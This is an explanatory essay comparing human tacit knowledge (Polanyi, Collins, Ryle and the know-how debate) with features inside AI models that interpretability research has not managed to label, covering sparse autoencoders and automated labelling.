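# Tacit expert knowledge as a precedent for machine skills that resist description

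## Skills people cannot state and model features without names

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that guides what people do although they cannot state it. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea in the 1950s and later summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. The usual examples are riding a bicycle and recognising a face, and a less familiar one is sorting newly hatched chicks by sex. More recently, researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have found something similar in parts of a model that contribute to skilled output but that nobody has managed to describe. Some writers treat tacit knowledge in people as a precedent for these undescribed parts of models.

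People can catch a ball without being able to say how they do it. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they know whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball coming straight at them. Seventeen never mentioned the changing angle of their own gaze, which is the cue catchers are thought to use. The other, a physics graduate student, worked out the cue on the spot but described its use incorrectly.

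In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a small language model with the same design as OpenAI's GPT-2 and measured which words activate each of its units, the network's simplest working parts. Nearly three quarters of a unit's response was to words that share no concept his method could detect. This response was still reproducible, and sampling noise did not account for it.

### Activations, features and labels

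A language model is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces is called an activation. In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, the activation for each token (a word or word fragment) is 3,584 numbers long.

A single number in a model's activations seldom means much. Researchers usually assume that a property of the input corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of proportions across all the numbers, which may be strongly present, weakly present or absent. A direction taken to stand for one property of the input or the task is called a feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeats the classic illustration: take the numbers for "king", subtract those for "man", add those for "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". The assumption holds in many cases but not in all. A model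 may also well hold more features than its activations have numbers, so the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network whose job is to pull them apart. Its encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activation from the few entries that are left:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

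Training adjusts the numbers in $W$ and $b$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the version that the AI company Anthropic popularised, training penalises both the squared difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the sum of the entries of $f$. The second penalty pushes most of those entries to zero. Each entry of $f$ is one feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that spreads Gemma's 3,584 numbers over 16,384 features. Anthropic's largest autoencoder in 2024 had about 34 million features, which the company believed was still orders of magnitude short of a complete set.

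This training rewards the autoencoder only for rebuilding a list of numbers from a few parts, called features, so nothing guarantees that a person could name them. To label a feature after training, someone collects passages on which it is active and looks for what they share. Kim and colleagues give two easy cases. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" gets the label "mathematics", and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" gets "typos".

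People cannot label millions of features by hand, so automated interpretability gives the work to a language model. The procedure goes back to a team at OpenAI, who applied it to single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). Others later applied it to features. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) outlines the first step, in which an "explainer" model sees a text together with how strongly the neuron fired at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on. Next, a model given the explanation but not the true values predicts how strongly the neuron will fire on other text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Given the label "mathematics", the model should predict a high value at "algebra" and a value near zero at "breakfast". The label scores close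 to 1 if the actual values rise and fall in step with the predictions, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had written and scored an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. In a passage that AI Singapore (2024) reposted, the company acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. A later paper, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), tested the same explanations against two stricter standards. The neuron had to fire on all the texts that refer to the named concept and on no others, and interfering with the neuron had to change how the model handles the concept. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

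Newer scoring methods test whether a model can use a feature's label to pick out the passages, or the exact tokens, on which the feature is active. A natural language autoencoder, the subject of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), translates an activation directly into English without using a list of features. But a label's poor score is still hard to interpret, because the feature may have no single pattern to describe, or the explainer may have missed it.

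In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. They asked separately whether a feature is coherent, whether anyone can describe it, and whether the description is true. To test coherence, they showed a language model four stretches of protein on which the feature fires and one on which it does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Only 17 of 141 features passed. The descriptions of those 17 all named the right amino acid, but their further claims about context, such as that the feature fires where the protein binds zinc, held up in 11 of the 16 cases that they could check. The test was an unreliable measure of coherence, both for features that passed and for those that failed. A crude rule that only compared amino acids did slightly better at it than the language model, and one feature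 that failed it tracked zinc-binding sites quite well.

### Three senses of "cannot be told"

A skill is unreportable if its possessor cannot say how it works. Catching a ball is a clear example because the cue is so simple. If the ball is going to drop short, the catcher's angle of gaze rises and then falls. If it is going overhead, the angle rises faster and faster. If it is heading for the catcher's eye, the angle keeps rising but ever more slowly, and fielders adjust their running speed to maintain this last pattern. Some of Reed and colleagues' participants put their skill down to "experience". Others said they watched for the top of the ball's flight, which cannot be right, since fielders set off in the correct direction before the ball gets there. In later experiments, people who had heard about the cue still described its changes badly. When asked just after a catch to recognise the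 pattern they had followed, some confidently chose one that would have guaranteed a miss.

Observers, though, could describe the skill in a sentence. They still disagree about which description is right, and the catchers' own testimony plays no part in settling the question. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had participants chase balls in virtual reality with gravity secretly set a tenth stronger or weaker than normal. The participants' paths fitted a model in which catchers continually predict the landing point and assume normal gravity. This account differs from the one Reed and colleagues relied on.

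Separately, a skill or internal state is undescribed if no observer has yet described it correctly. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of move 37 in the second game that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Go experts. AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that called for it, but if so, no one has yet identified that pattern.

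Many features also lack descriptions, though they are hard to count. In Kim and colleagues' study, three interpretability researchers each gave a final verdict on 85 to 106 of Gemma's features by hand, and a classifier extended their verdicts to the rest. This process rated 45 to 51 percent of the features as well explained and 43 to 46 percent as active on mixed examples with no coherent pattern. These shares are rough because the classifier's verdicts matched a reference set poorly. The study also attributes the incoherent features to the sparse autoencoder rather than the explainer. If that is right, many features lack a label because the autoencoder divided the activation in the wrong places, and the missing labels are little evidence about whether the model works with something that people have no word for.

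Indescribable is the strongest of the three terms. It means that no observer could describe the skill or state in words people can use, whatever the effort or vocabulary. There are candidates but no agreed example. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, proposes Cook Ding, the butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi* whose knife always finds the gap between the bones. The best angle of the wrist depends on the width of the gap, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the previous stroke, and so on in a loop. Cheng argues that writing down this kind of knowledge is impossible in principle, because the knowledge is continuous and written rules come in separate pieces. Yet Cheng also accepts that a thick enough manual could in theory cover every case and that the difficulty is practical, which would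 make the butcher's skill unwieldy to describe, not indescribable. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any machine concept may have a description in ordinary language, though a long and cumbersome one. They want new words mainly so that people can refer to such concepts briefly and combine them.

Human cases of tacit knowledge usually show that people cannot report how their own skill works. Someone who catches a ball can't usefully explain how, but a psychologist with a film of the catch may be able to explain a great deal. The worry about models is that some features have not been described, or cannot be, even by researchers who can read every number in the activations.

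### The argument from precedent

The reasoning that leads from experts to models has five steps:

1. Experts have reliable skills that they cannot state.
2. Some of what AI models do well depends on internal states for which nobody has found an adequate label.
3. The two are alike in what makes them hard to state.
4. So missing labels are to be expected, and they do not show that the competence is unsound.
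5. And people or machines can pass such competence on without describing it.

Cheng compares apprenticeship to model training, matching the master's "wrong" to the computation of the model's error and the apprentice's sudden insight to a sharp drop in that error. Afterwards, the apprentice performs correctly without being able to explain why, and the model answers correctly using parameters that nobody can read. *TACIT* (2026), named after Polanyi's term, presents a network that learned to solve mazes from a million examples without being given a rule to avoid walls. It compares the network to a chess expert who sees strong moves but cannot fully explain what makes them strong.

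Step 1 is less secure than it sounds, because some psychologists deny that anyone has satisfactorily shown a gap between the knowledge that controls a person's behaviour and what the person can report. Reed and colleagues chose ball catching partly to answer this objection, since anyone can tell whether their gaze is moving up or down.

Step 2 contains two claims, that the label is missing and that the competence depends on the unlabelled state. Establishing the second requires removing or altering the state and seeing whether performance suffers. Jedryszek and Crook state that they have not done this for their protein features. Oskin did intervene, and found that eight of the 46,080 components in his small model are typically enough to produce a given prediction when all the others at that position are switched off. This does not show that the unnamed three quarters of a unit's response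 produces the predictions. In the predictions he traced in detail, across 18 models, the links between components that no token could describe made up a median of only 2 percent per model.

The analogy depends on step 3, for which Cheng and Oskin propose different causes. Cheng points to the mismatch between continuous skill and separate words. Oskin suspects that a unit fires if the input matches any item on a long list. The items need not resemble one another, so no single word covers them, but the list itself would be a good description. Neither cause seems to apply to the catchers' cue, which is a single angle that can be explained in a sentence, but the catchers lack access to it.

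Step 4 contains two conclusions. The first is that anyone used to experts who cannot explain themselves should not be surprised by features without labels. The second is about trust, and it depends heavily on the word "reliable" in step 1, because people rely on a catcher who cannot explain catching after seeing the catches. Ronge and colleagues reach a related view of models from a different direction. They found that features respond unpredictably when researchers turn them up or down, so they recommend putting less weight on interpreting internal representations and more on predicting and controlling a model's outputs.

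Step 5 can be tested directly, whether or not the analogy holds. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports a small test in which four chess grandmasters got better at finding the moves of the program AlphaZero after studying example positions for concepts that had no human name.

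## Polanyi's tacit knowing and Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

Whether experts are a good precedent for AI models depends on why experts cannot state what they know. Michael Polanyi's explanation for every skill was that the expert's attention is on something else. The sociologist Harry Collins later argued that knowledge goes unstated for three different reasons, and that in two of these cases someone could in principle write it down.

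Polanyi came to the study of knowledge from physical chemistry. *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (Smith, 2003) describes how Polanyi worked on crystal structure and reaction rates in Berlin, left when Hitler came to power, and became professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, where he moved to a chair in social sciences in 1948. His two main books on knowledge are *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). He wanted to explain how scientists find promising ideas and recognise good solutions, because he was convinced that no set of rules could account for either. He took ordinary perception as his model.

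### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, separates two kinds of awareness. Someone who recognises a friend focuses on the friend's face, which Polanyi calls focal awareness. They also take in the set of the eyes, the line of the jaw and many other features without focusing on them, which he calls subsidiary awareness. The features serve as clues, and the person attends *from* them *to* the face. People struggle to say how they recognise a face because they know its features mainly through the whole they form.

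Some clues, such as the tension of the eye muscles, are impossible to feel, while others can be seen at the edge of the visual field. Polanyi suggests moving a finger back and forth while looking at it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper. The finger seems to swell as it comes closer, because the paper hides the surroundings that normally keep its apparent size steady.

We recognise a face by more clues than we can describe. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) notes that the British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. The result was only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over pictures of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking about.

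Using a tool works the same way. A person feeling their way through the dark with a stick at first notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and feel the tip of the stick touching things. The pressure on the hand is still there, but it has become a sign of something further away.

Polanyi thought that this arrangement breaks down if people turn their attention back to the clues. A pianist who concentrates on his fingers can paralyse himself, and someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening to its sound will find that it loses its meaning. He supported the claim with everyday examples, not measurements. He also accepted that studying a skilled movement can identify some of its parts and help with training, and that taking a performance apart can deepen a person's grasp of it if the person then puts it back together. The disruption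 affects a performer while performing and does not prevent an observer from describing the skill.

As experimental evidence, Polanyi cited work that the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary published in 1949 and 1951. They briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but they could not identify them when questioned. The psychologist C. W. Eriksen challenged the finding in 1956. Polanyi says that Eriksen accepted it in a 1960 survey, although that survey is better known for casting doubt on perception without awareness.

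Even if the effect is real, the experimenters could very easily describe the knowledge, since they had the list of shock syllables. An experiment by Hefferline and his colleagues is a stronger case. A participant learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight to feel. Polanyi calls this kind of knowledge unspecifiable in a stronger sense. But the experimenters could detect the twitch by amplifying its electrical signal a million times, so this is another skill that the person who has it cannot report but an observer can fully describe.

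Polanyi imagines a physiologist who has mapped everything that happens in the eyes and brain of a person looking at something. This is the closest thing in his work to a researcher reading a model's activations. Polanyi explains that the physiologist still does not see what the person sees, because he looks *at* the nerve signals, while the person attends *from* them to the object. He compares the physiologist to an onlooker who studies the optics of a telescope while someone else admires Jupiter's moons through it. The onlooker can explain the telescope but does not see the moons. On this account, the outsider lacks the other person's experience, but a researcher who only wants to label a feature does not need it.

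Polanyi also argues that the parts of a machine mean nothing on their own, and that people understand them through the job they do together. The springs and balance wheel of his wristwatch make sense to someone who knows that a watch tells the time. If the same is true of language models, collecting the passages on which a feature is active may be a poor way to find out what the feature means, and examining its effect on the model's output may be better.

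### The bicycle rule

Cycling is one of Polanyi's standard examples of knowledge that people cannot put into words, but he describes the skill himself. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side must steer into a curve on that side, whose radius should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of the lean.

The full version takes only a few lines. Suppose that a bicycle and rider of mass $m$, with their centre of mass a distance $h$ from the ground along the frame, lean at an angle $\theta$ from the vertical. Gravity tips them further over with a torque of $mgh\sin\theta$. If they travel at speed $v$ around a circle of radius $r$ towards the side of the lean, they also experience an outward force of $mv^2/r$, which pushes them back up with a torque of $(mv^2/r)\,h\cos\theta$. The two torques cancel when

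$$r = \frac{v^2}{g\tan\theta}$$

Mass and height drop out. For small angles, $\tan\theta$ is almost equal to $\theta$ in radians, which gives Polanyi's version.

At 5 metres per second (18 km/h) and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is $25/(9.81 \times 0.0875)$, or about 29 metres. At 10 metres per second it is about 117 metres, four times as much, because the speed is squared. If the slower cyclist leans at 10 degrees, the radius is a little over 14 metres. The bicycle keeps falling if the curve is wider than the rule prescribes, and comes back up if it is tighter. Wertheim (2007), in *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, gives the rule with a sine in place of the tangent, which changes the answer by about 11 centimetres at 5 degrees and the lower speed.

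Nobody learns to ride a bicycle from this rule. A rider would have to measure the speed and the lean, work out the radius, steer to match it, and then start again because the lean had already changed. The rule also gives only the curve that keeps the lean constant and doesn't specify how much more sharply to turn to get upright. Polanyi calls such knowledge "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". Wertheim says novices very quickly pick up the much simpler advice to steer towards the side on which they are falling, but even then they have to find out how far and how soon to steer.

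So a skill can be describable even if nobody can learn it from the description. People do not learn to cycle by reading instructions, but this is no evidence that cycling is indescribable. Likewise, if nobody could acquire a model's skill by reading about it, that would not be evidence that the skill is indescribable. A correct label for a feature might also not help anyone who wants to do what the model does.

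Polanyi thought that descriptions could help people learn a skill. Someone who has never seen a car can learn a driving manual by heart, match its pictures to the parts of a real car and start practising. As they improve, the text moves to the back of their mind and they rely on skill instead. But someone always has to work out how the words apply to the world, and Polanyi believed that more words could never fully explain how to do this. He concluded that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge.

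### Collins's three reasons for silence

Collins thought that Polanyi had made tacit knowledge more mysterious than it is, so his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) begins with explicit knowledge. The Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2011) published reviews of the book by the physician Stephen Henry and the philosopher Charles Lowney, along with a reply from Collins.

Collins uses "string" for anything with a pattern that someone could interpret, such as print, a photograph or the sound waves of speech. Knowledge is explicit if strings can pass it on in the right circumstances. He lists four ways to make knowledge explicit: giving a longer string (saying more), turning one string into another (decoding a message), building a machine that does the task, and explaining the task scientifically. The bicycle rule is an example of scientific explanation, and Collins found it ironic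 that Polanyi offered it so soon after presenting cycling as a skill people cannot put into words.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated because of how people deal with one another. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what a learner needs to hear, a problem Collins calls "mismatched saliences". He found a good deal of relational knowledge among scientists learning to build a new kind of laser. The right question can often bring it out, though never all of it at once. When Henry and his colleagues filmed medical appointments and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings, most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things that people had failed to notice at the time.

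Somatic tacit knowledge goes unstated because of the limits of the human body. Henry imagines a rash that depends on slight changes in body temperature and antibody levels. The patient can't feel either, but a machine could record both, and its readings might yield an equation that predicts the rash. Collins's main example is cycling. He points out that its difficulty depends on where people live, because a bicycle would topple more slowly on the Moon. Lunar gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's, so a fall would take roughly two and a half times as long, and the rider would have more time to apply a rule.

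Collective tacit knowledge goes unstated because it depends on social judgements that shift with the context. A flow chart for diagnosing rashes depends on the patient having judged the rash worth showing to a doctor, and Henry notes that the threshold for this varies between cultures. Collins believes that no one can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he doesn't rule out that a future science of society might.

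Most skills draw on all three kinds of tacit knowledge, which feel alike to the person who has them. A machine can take over much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins holds that judging how imperfect an acceptable loaf can be requires collective tacit knowledge.

### Where an unlabelled feature would fit

Some features lack labels for much the same reason that relational knowledge stays tacit. For example, the pattern in Jedryszek and Crook's zinc-binding feature was there, but the crude test measured something else. A learner can ask the baker about what was left out, but a researcher studying a feature has to run another analysis.

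Somatic knowledge is a closer match for features that respond to a great many things. Researchers have every number in the activation but cannot hold thousands of them in mind. If Oskin is right about the long lists, the obstacle is human capacity. But the limits in the cyclist's case are the cyclist's own, whereas here they are those of the people observing the model.

Collins counts building a machine that performs a skill as one of four ways to make the skill explicit. By that standard, everything a neural network does is already explicit, with or without labels. In his reply to the Polanyi Society reviewers, Collins added that nobody would build a machine that they could not use or interpret. That was reasonable for machines whose parts people had designed, but the numbers inside a language model are set by training, and people use such models every day without being able to interpret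 most of what is inside them. A working machine therefore no longer guarantees that anyone can explain the skill.

Collective tacit knowledge probably explains few missing labels, even though it looks like the best candidate for something indescribable in a model. A feature that responds to rudeness may depend on conventions that nobody could spell out as rules, but it would still be easy to label, because "rude" is enough for any reader who shares those conventions. Such a label points to something people already know how to recognise, and Polanyi thought all definitions of things in the world ultimately had to work this way. Features that are hard to label are more likely to be those that match nothing in people's shared practice.

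Collins also denied that machines have collective knowledge, but some of his examples are now out of date. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, recalls that Collins argued computers would never drive through traffic to a destination and cannot tell when a word is misspelled on purpose. Self-driving cars now navigate traffic, and current language models usually recognise a deliberate misspelling. Collins could reply that these judgements come from the people who produced the systems' training data. Even if so, the systems now perform well enough that performance alone doesn't show what they lack.

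### Polanyi's defenders

Lowney's main complaint in 2011 was that Collins had defined tacit knowledge by whether anyone could make it explicit. For Polanyi, whether knowledge is tacit depends on how a person is using it. A driver who once memorised the manual and now drives without thinking of it is relying on that knowledge tacitly, even though the manual still states it explicitly. Henry made a similar point about doctors, who experience all three of Collins's kinds in the same way when they treat a patient. Collins did not dispute that knowledge can be tacit at one moment and explicit at another. He was interested in how knowledge moves between people, and said that individual creativity did not interest him.

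Collins and Lowney disagree more sharply about the body. Collins compares bodily skills to the way a sieve sorts stones by size without knowing anything. Lowney objects that a sieve never invents anything, whereas a fighter's body may find a good response to an unfamiliar blow, and a jazz musician's hands may help find the next chord. In the Polanyi Society exchange, Collins answered that society decides what counts as a good move. Hitting an opponent on the head with a baseball bat would end the fight, but it would not be good martial arts. Lowney now accepts this but maintains that the body still suggests new moves and that social rules select among them.

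Part of the dispute is a misunderstanding. Lowney had given a master craftsman's skill as an example of relational knowledge, and Collins objected that such a skill contains all three kinds. Lowney's 2026 paper still classes what apprentices learn as relational. This makes Collins seem to claim that a master could write down the whole craft if somebody asked the right questions, which he does not believe.

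### Whether a neural network can know tacitly

Polanyi wrote that however perfectly a machine reproduced the outward signs of thought, people would be right to refuse to ascribe thought or feeling to it, because a mind works and dwells in a body. By dwelling in something, he means relying on it as people rely on their own limbs, or as a practised user relies on a stick. In a passage quoted by the Polanyi scholar Stefania Jha, he says that people understand the meaning of things by dwelling in them, not by looking at them. He also held that knowledge needs a person who is committed to its truth, which is why he called his book *Personal Knowledge*.

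Lowney thinks that neural networks come closer to Polanyi's account of tacit knowing than Polanyi expected. His 2026 paper, a shorter version of a 2022 chapter, compares a network's inputs to clues and its output to the whole that they form. He illustrates this with a portrait of the journalist Ida B. Wells made of many small photographs, in which the face disappears when the viewer examines the photographs one by one. He likens training to the way a martial artist's body slowly gets a punch right. He also compares the layers between input and output, whose functions programmers cannot directly read off, to clues that people cannot specify.

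He also borrows an explanation for this from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. The concepts people use to describe what a network does belong to a higher level than the processing, so they never quite fit it. This is another possible reason for missing labels, besides the two Cheng and Oskin propose. It can't be the full explanation, because many features do fit ordinary concepts, such as "mathematics" and "typos". Lowney overstates the difficulty when he says the processing in these layers is too complex to take apart.

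Lowney draws the comparison but denies that current systems know anything tacitly. He argues that they do not dwell in their clues, and that people supply nearly all of the meaning in their inputs and outputs. A future machine might have tacit knowledge if it had the right bodily functions, a social life of the right kind and some independence. He offers no test for whether a system dwells in its clues, so it is hard to see what would settle the question. Collins thinks a machine would need much less of a body. People who have been blind from birth can talk well about colour, which suggests to him that much collective knowledge is in a community's language. He thinks machines lack a share in human social life.

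In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) ask whether a machine can have the structure Polanyi described, leaving aside whether it can be a knower in his personal sense. Their example is a computer memory that stores linked records and follows paths between them. Sometimes two records are assigned the same address. If the memory leaves these collisions in place, each step gets a confidence score below 1, and a path's score is the product of the scores of its steps. With 0.9 at each step, a two-step path scores 0.81 and a six-step path scores 0.53, so the memory favours shorter paths without any stated rule. If the memory repairs every collision, its records become exact and open to audit, but it loses this preference because every step, and therefore every path, scores 1.

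They present this as an exact counterpart of the pianist who falters when he attends to his fingers. They distinguish tacit knowledge that a new query can bring out from tacit knowledge that disappears when it is made fully explicit. They match Collins's relational kind to the memory's stored links and his somatic kind to its preferences among paths, but find nothing in the memory that corresponds to his collective kind. Two of the four authors work for the company that sells a hardware version of the memory.

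The example shows that a machine can have a preference that is destroyed by making it fully explicit. But this depends on the memory having two modes, and an ordinary language model has no switch between modes. Researchers can record all of its activations while it writes without changing the text.

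## Knowing how and knowing that

Polanyi and Collins both thought that experts who cannot explain a skill still know something, but philosophers disagree about whether what they know is a fact. Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something is a different kind of knowledge from knowing that a statement is true. His opponents, the intellectualists, hold that people who know how to do something know a fact about how to do it. If the intellectualists are right, there may be a fact to discover behind a skill that nobody has described, though on Ryle's view there may not be.

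### Ryle's case for two kinds of knowledge

Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, argues that no list of truths would make a stupid chess player a good one. He imagines a clever player telling a stupid one every rule and tactical maxim she can think of. Even if the stupid player memorised them all, he might still play badly, because he might not think of the right maxim when he needs it or might not see how to apply it.

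Ryle thought that acting intelligently means doing one thing in a certain way, rather than thinking first and then acting. In his example from *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a clown trips and tumbles much as clumsy people do, but does so on purpose, after rehearsal and at the right moment. Readers usually take Ryle to mean that know-how is a set of dispositions, or tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances. A good chess player, for instance, tends to spot traps, protect threatened pieces and learn from mistakes. Ryle distinguished know-how from blind habit, such as the tricks a trainer drills into a circus seal. Bäckström and Gustafsson see this distinction as a reason not to read him as reducing the mind to behaviour.

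Ryle says that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, although later in the same address he says that experts "cannot tell us what they know" and can only show it. He thought that people work out the principles of a practice after others have become good at it, as Aristotle did for reasoning and Mrs Beeton did for Victorian cookery. The principles are useful to beginners, but someone can cook well without ever having considered them, or teach them well and cook badly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) reports both mismatches in language models. The models chose effective compiler settings but gave wrong explanations of why they worked, and in another task they diagnosed problems correctly but failed to fix them.

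### The regress

Ryle's main argument is that if every intelligent act depended on first considering a truth, nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives a version with these premises:

1. Whenever people do something, they use their knowledge of how to do it.
2. Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some proposition, meaning something that is either true or false.
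3. To use their knowledge of a proposition, people must first contemplate it.
4. Contemplating a proposition is itself something people do.

Suppose a cyclist turns a corner. By premise 1, she uses her knowledge of how to turn, and by premise 2, this is knowledge of some proposition, perhaps that steering into the lean keeps the bicycle up. By premise 3, she must contemplate that proposition before she turns. But contemplating is also something she does, so it requires her to know how to contemplate. That means knowing a second proposition, which she must contemplate first, and so on without end, so she could never turn. Since cyclists do turn corners, at least one premise is false, and Ryle rejects the second.

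Intellectualists reject the other premises. Premise 1 fails for things people do by accident, since a clumsy person who falls over is not using any knowledge of how to fall. If the premise covers only intentional actions, the regress stops as soon as someone contemplates a proposition without intending to. Premise 3 also looks wrong. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out in 1975 that people leaving a room turn the knob and push, using their knowledge that this opens the door, without considering any proposition. In *Know How*, Stanley (2011) argues that people resist intellectualism because they mistakenly think factual knowledge can only be contemplated, when it can be directly involved in action.

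Ryle's argument doesn't need to appeal to contemplation. The bad chess player knows the maxim but not how to apply it, so perhaps using any proposition requires know-how. If that know-how is knowledge of a further proposition, the player has to apply that one too, and the regress returns. Intellectualists reply that applying a proposition need not be a further intelligent act. For example, a driver who knows that the light is red can brake without first using any other knowledge. Stanley adds that Ryle would face the same problem, because if using a fact requires know-how, then using know-how should require more know-how.

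Brian Weatherson published a newer version of the regress argument in 2017 that does not depend on intentional action. A driver who remembers to check the blind spot is acting intelligently even though nobody decides to remember. If recalling the relevant fact is itself intelligent, it seems to need its own know-how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualists can reply that remembering is evidence of the driver's know-how without being guided by it, much as a tree's rings are evidence of its age. This stops the regress but does not explain why some drivers remember and others forget, which is the kind of question Ryle originally asked about the two chess players.

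The regress refutes the idea that people consult a rule before every skilled act, but it does not rule out a state with factual content that guides the act directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* objects that intellectualists can't assume such states when they argue against Ryle, because part of what he disputed was that intelligence needs them.

### Knowing that this is a way to ride

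Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism in their 2001 paper "Knowing How" with an argument from English grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact that answers the question "Where could I find one?" Sentences with "who", "what" and "when" work the same way. "Mary knows how to ride a bicycle" appears to have the same structure, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers "How could I ride one?" She needs only one answer, just as someone who knows one pasta recipe knows how to make pasta.

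Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis of the sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". It is true if and only if there is some relevant way of riding, $w$, such that:

- Hannah knows that $w$ is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and
- she thinks of this proposition under a "practical mode of presentation".

They need the second condition because the first is too easy to meet. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a beginner, "That is a way you could swim too." The beginner now knows that this way of swimming is a way for her to swim, but she still can't swim.

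A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. A man who sees on a shop's security screen that somebody's coat is caught in a door may not realise that it is his own. Once he does, he pulls it free, because he is now thinking about the same coat in a way that leads him to act. Stanley and Williamson hold that a cyclist likewise thinks of a way of riding differently from someone who has only watched it.

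Critics find the idea obscure or circular. If thinking of a way of swimming "practically" just means thinking of it as someone who knows how to swim does, the analysis assumes what it should explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that such modes cannot solve the beginner's problem. Stanley had tried to solve it without them. He suggested that "That is how you could swim" may be about what the beginner could do after training or about what she could do now, and that only knowing the second amounts to knowing how. Glick answers with the case of Mary, a good swimmer who forgets how she swims, though her body has not changed. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that this is how she can swim now, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool.

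Carlotta Pavese gives the most definite account of practical modes, comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task down into the smallest operations that a particular machine can carry out and specifies how to combine them. On her view, people think of a task practically if they represent it through instructions that they can already follow, so anyone who has the representation also has the ability. This would explain why Polanyi's bicycle rule does not help learners. They cannot carry out its instructions, though a robot with the right sensors might.

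Ryle had two further objections, based on how people learn. First, he thought people could partly know how to do something, and improve, but could not partly know a fact. Pavese replies that someone can know in part who came to a party, and that learning a skill gradually may mean learning more parts of an answer. Second, Ryle argued that people can pass on facts by telling others, but not how to swim. Intellectualists can reply that an eyewitness to a murder has factual knowledge that a listener does not acquire just by hearing about it.

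The argument from grammar is weaker in other languages. In French, "Marie sait nager" is literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how". Russian has a separate verb, *umet'*, that never introduces a question or a "that" clause, and Russian speakers can say that John knows how to play the piano but does not *umet'* play it. Intellectualists reply that the first half of that sentence is about how people in general play and the second is about John himself. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) suggests that scientists who spoke only Japanese would not look at motor processes in a study of knowledge-how. Whatever the right analysis of these sentences, the grammar of "knows how" is weak evidence about the processes that let a cyclist ride.

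### A pianist, a ski instructor and patients with amnesia

Early intellectualists used two cases to argue that know-how is not an ability. A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, but she still seems to know how. A ski instructor may know how to do a jump that she teaches but can't do herself.

In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005), like other critics, distinguishes having a general ability from being able to use it in the circumstances. On this view, the pianist keeps her ability, much as any pianist does in a room without a piano. The instructor seems to know how people do the jump but not how to do it herself, like someone who has learned the bicycle rule. If so, neither is a case of know-how without ability. Several later intellectualists, including Pavese, accept that the two go together.

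Ability without know-how is easier to find. The philosopher Katherine Hawley imagines Susie, who smokes to annoy Joe. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand how she taps the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. She annoys him every time, yet she does not know how to annoy him. A tendency to succeed is therefore not enough for know-how, and Ryle's dispositions have to include something like doing the thing on purpose.

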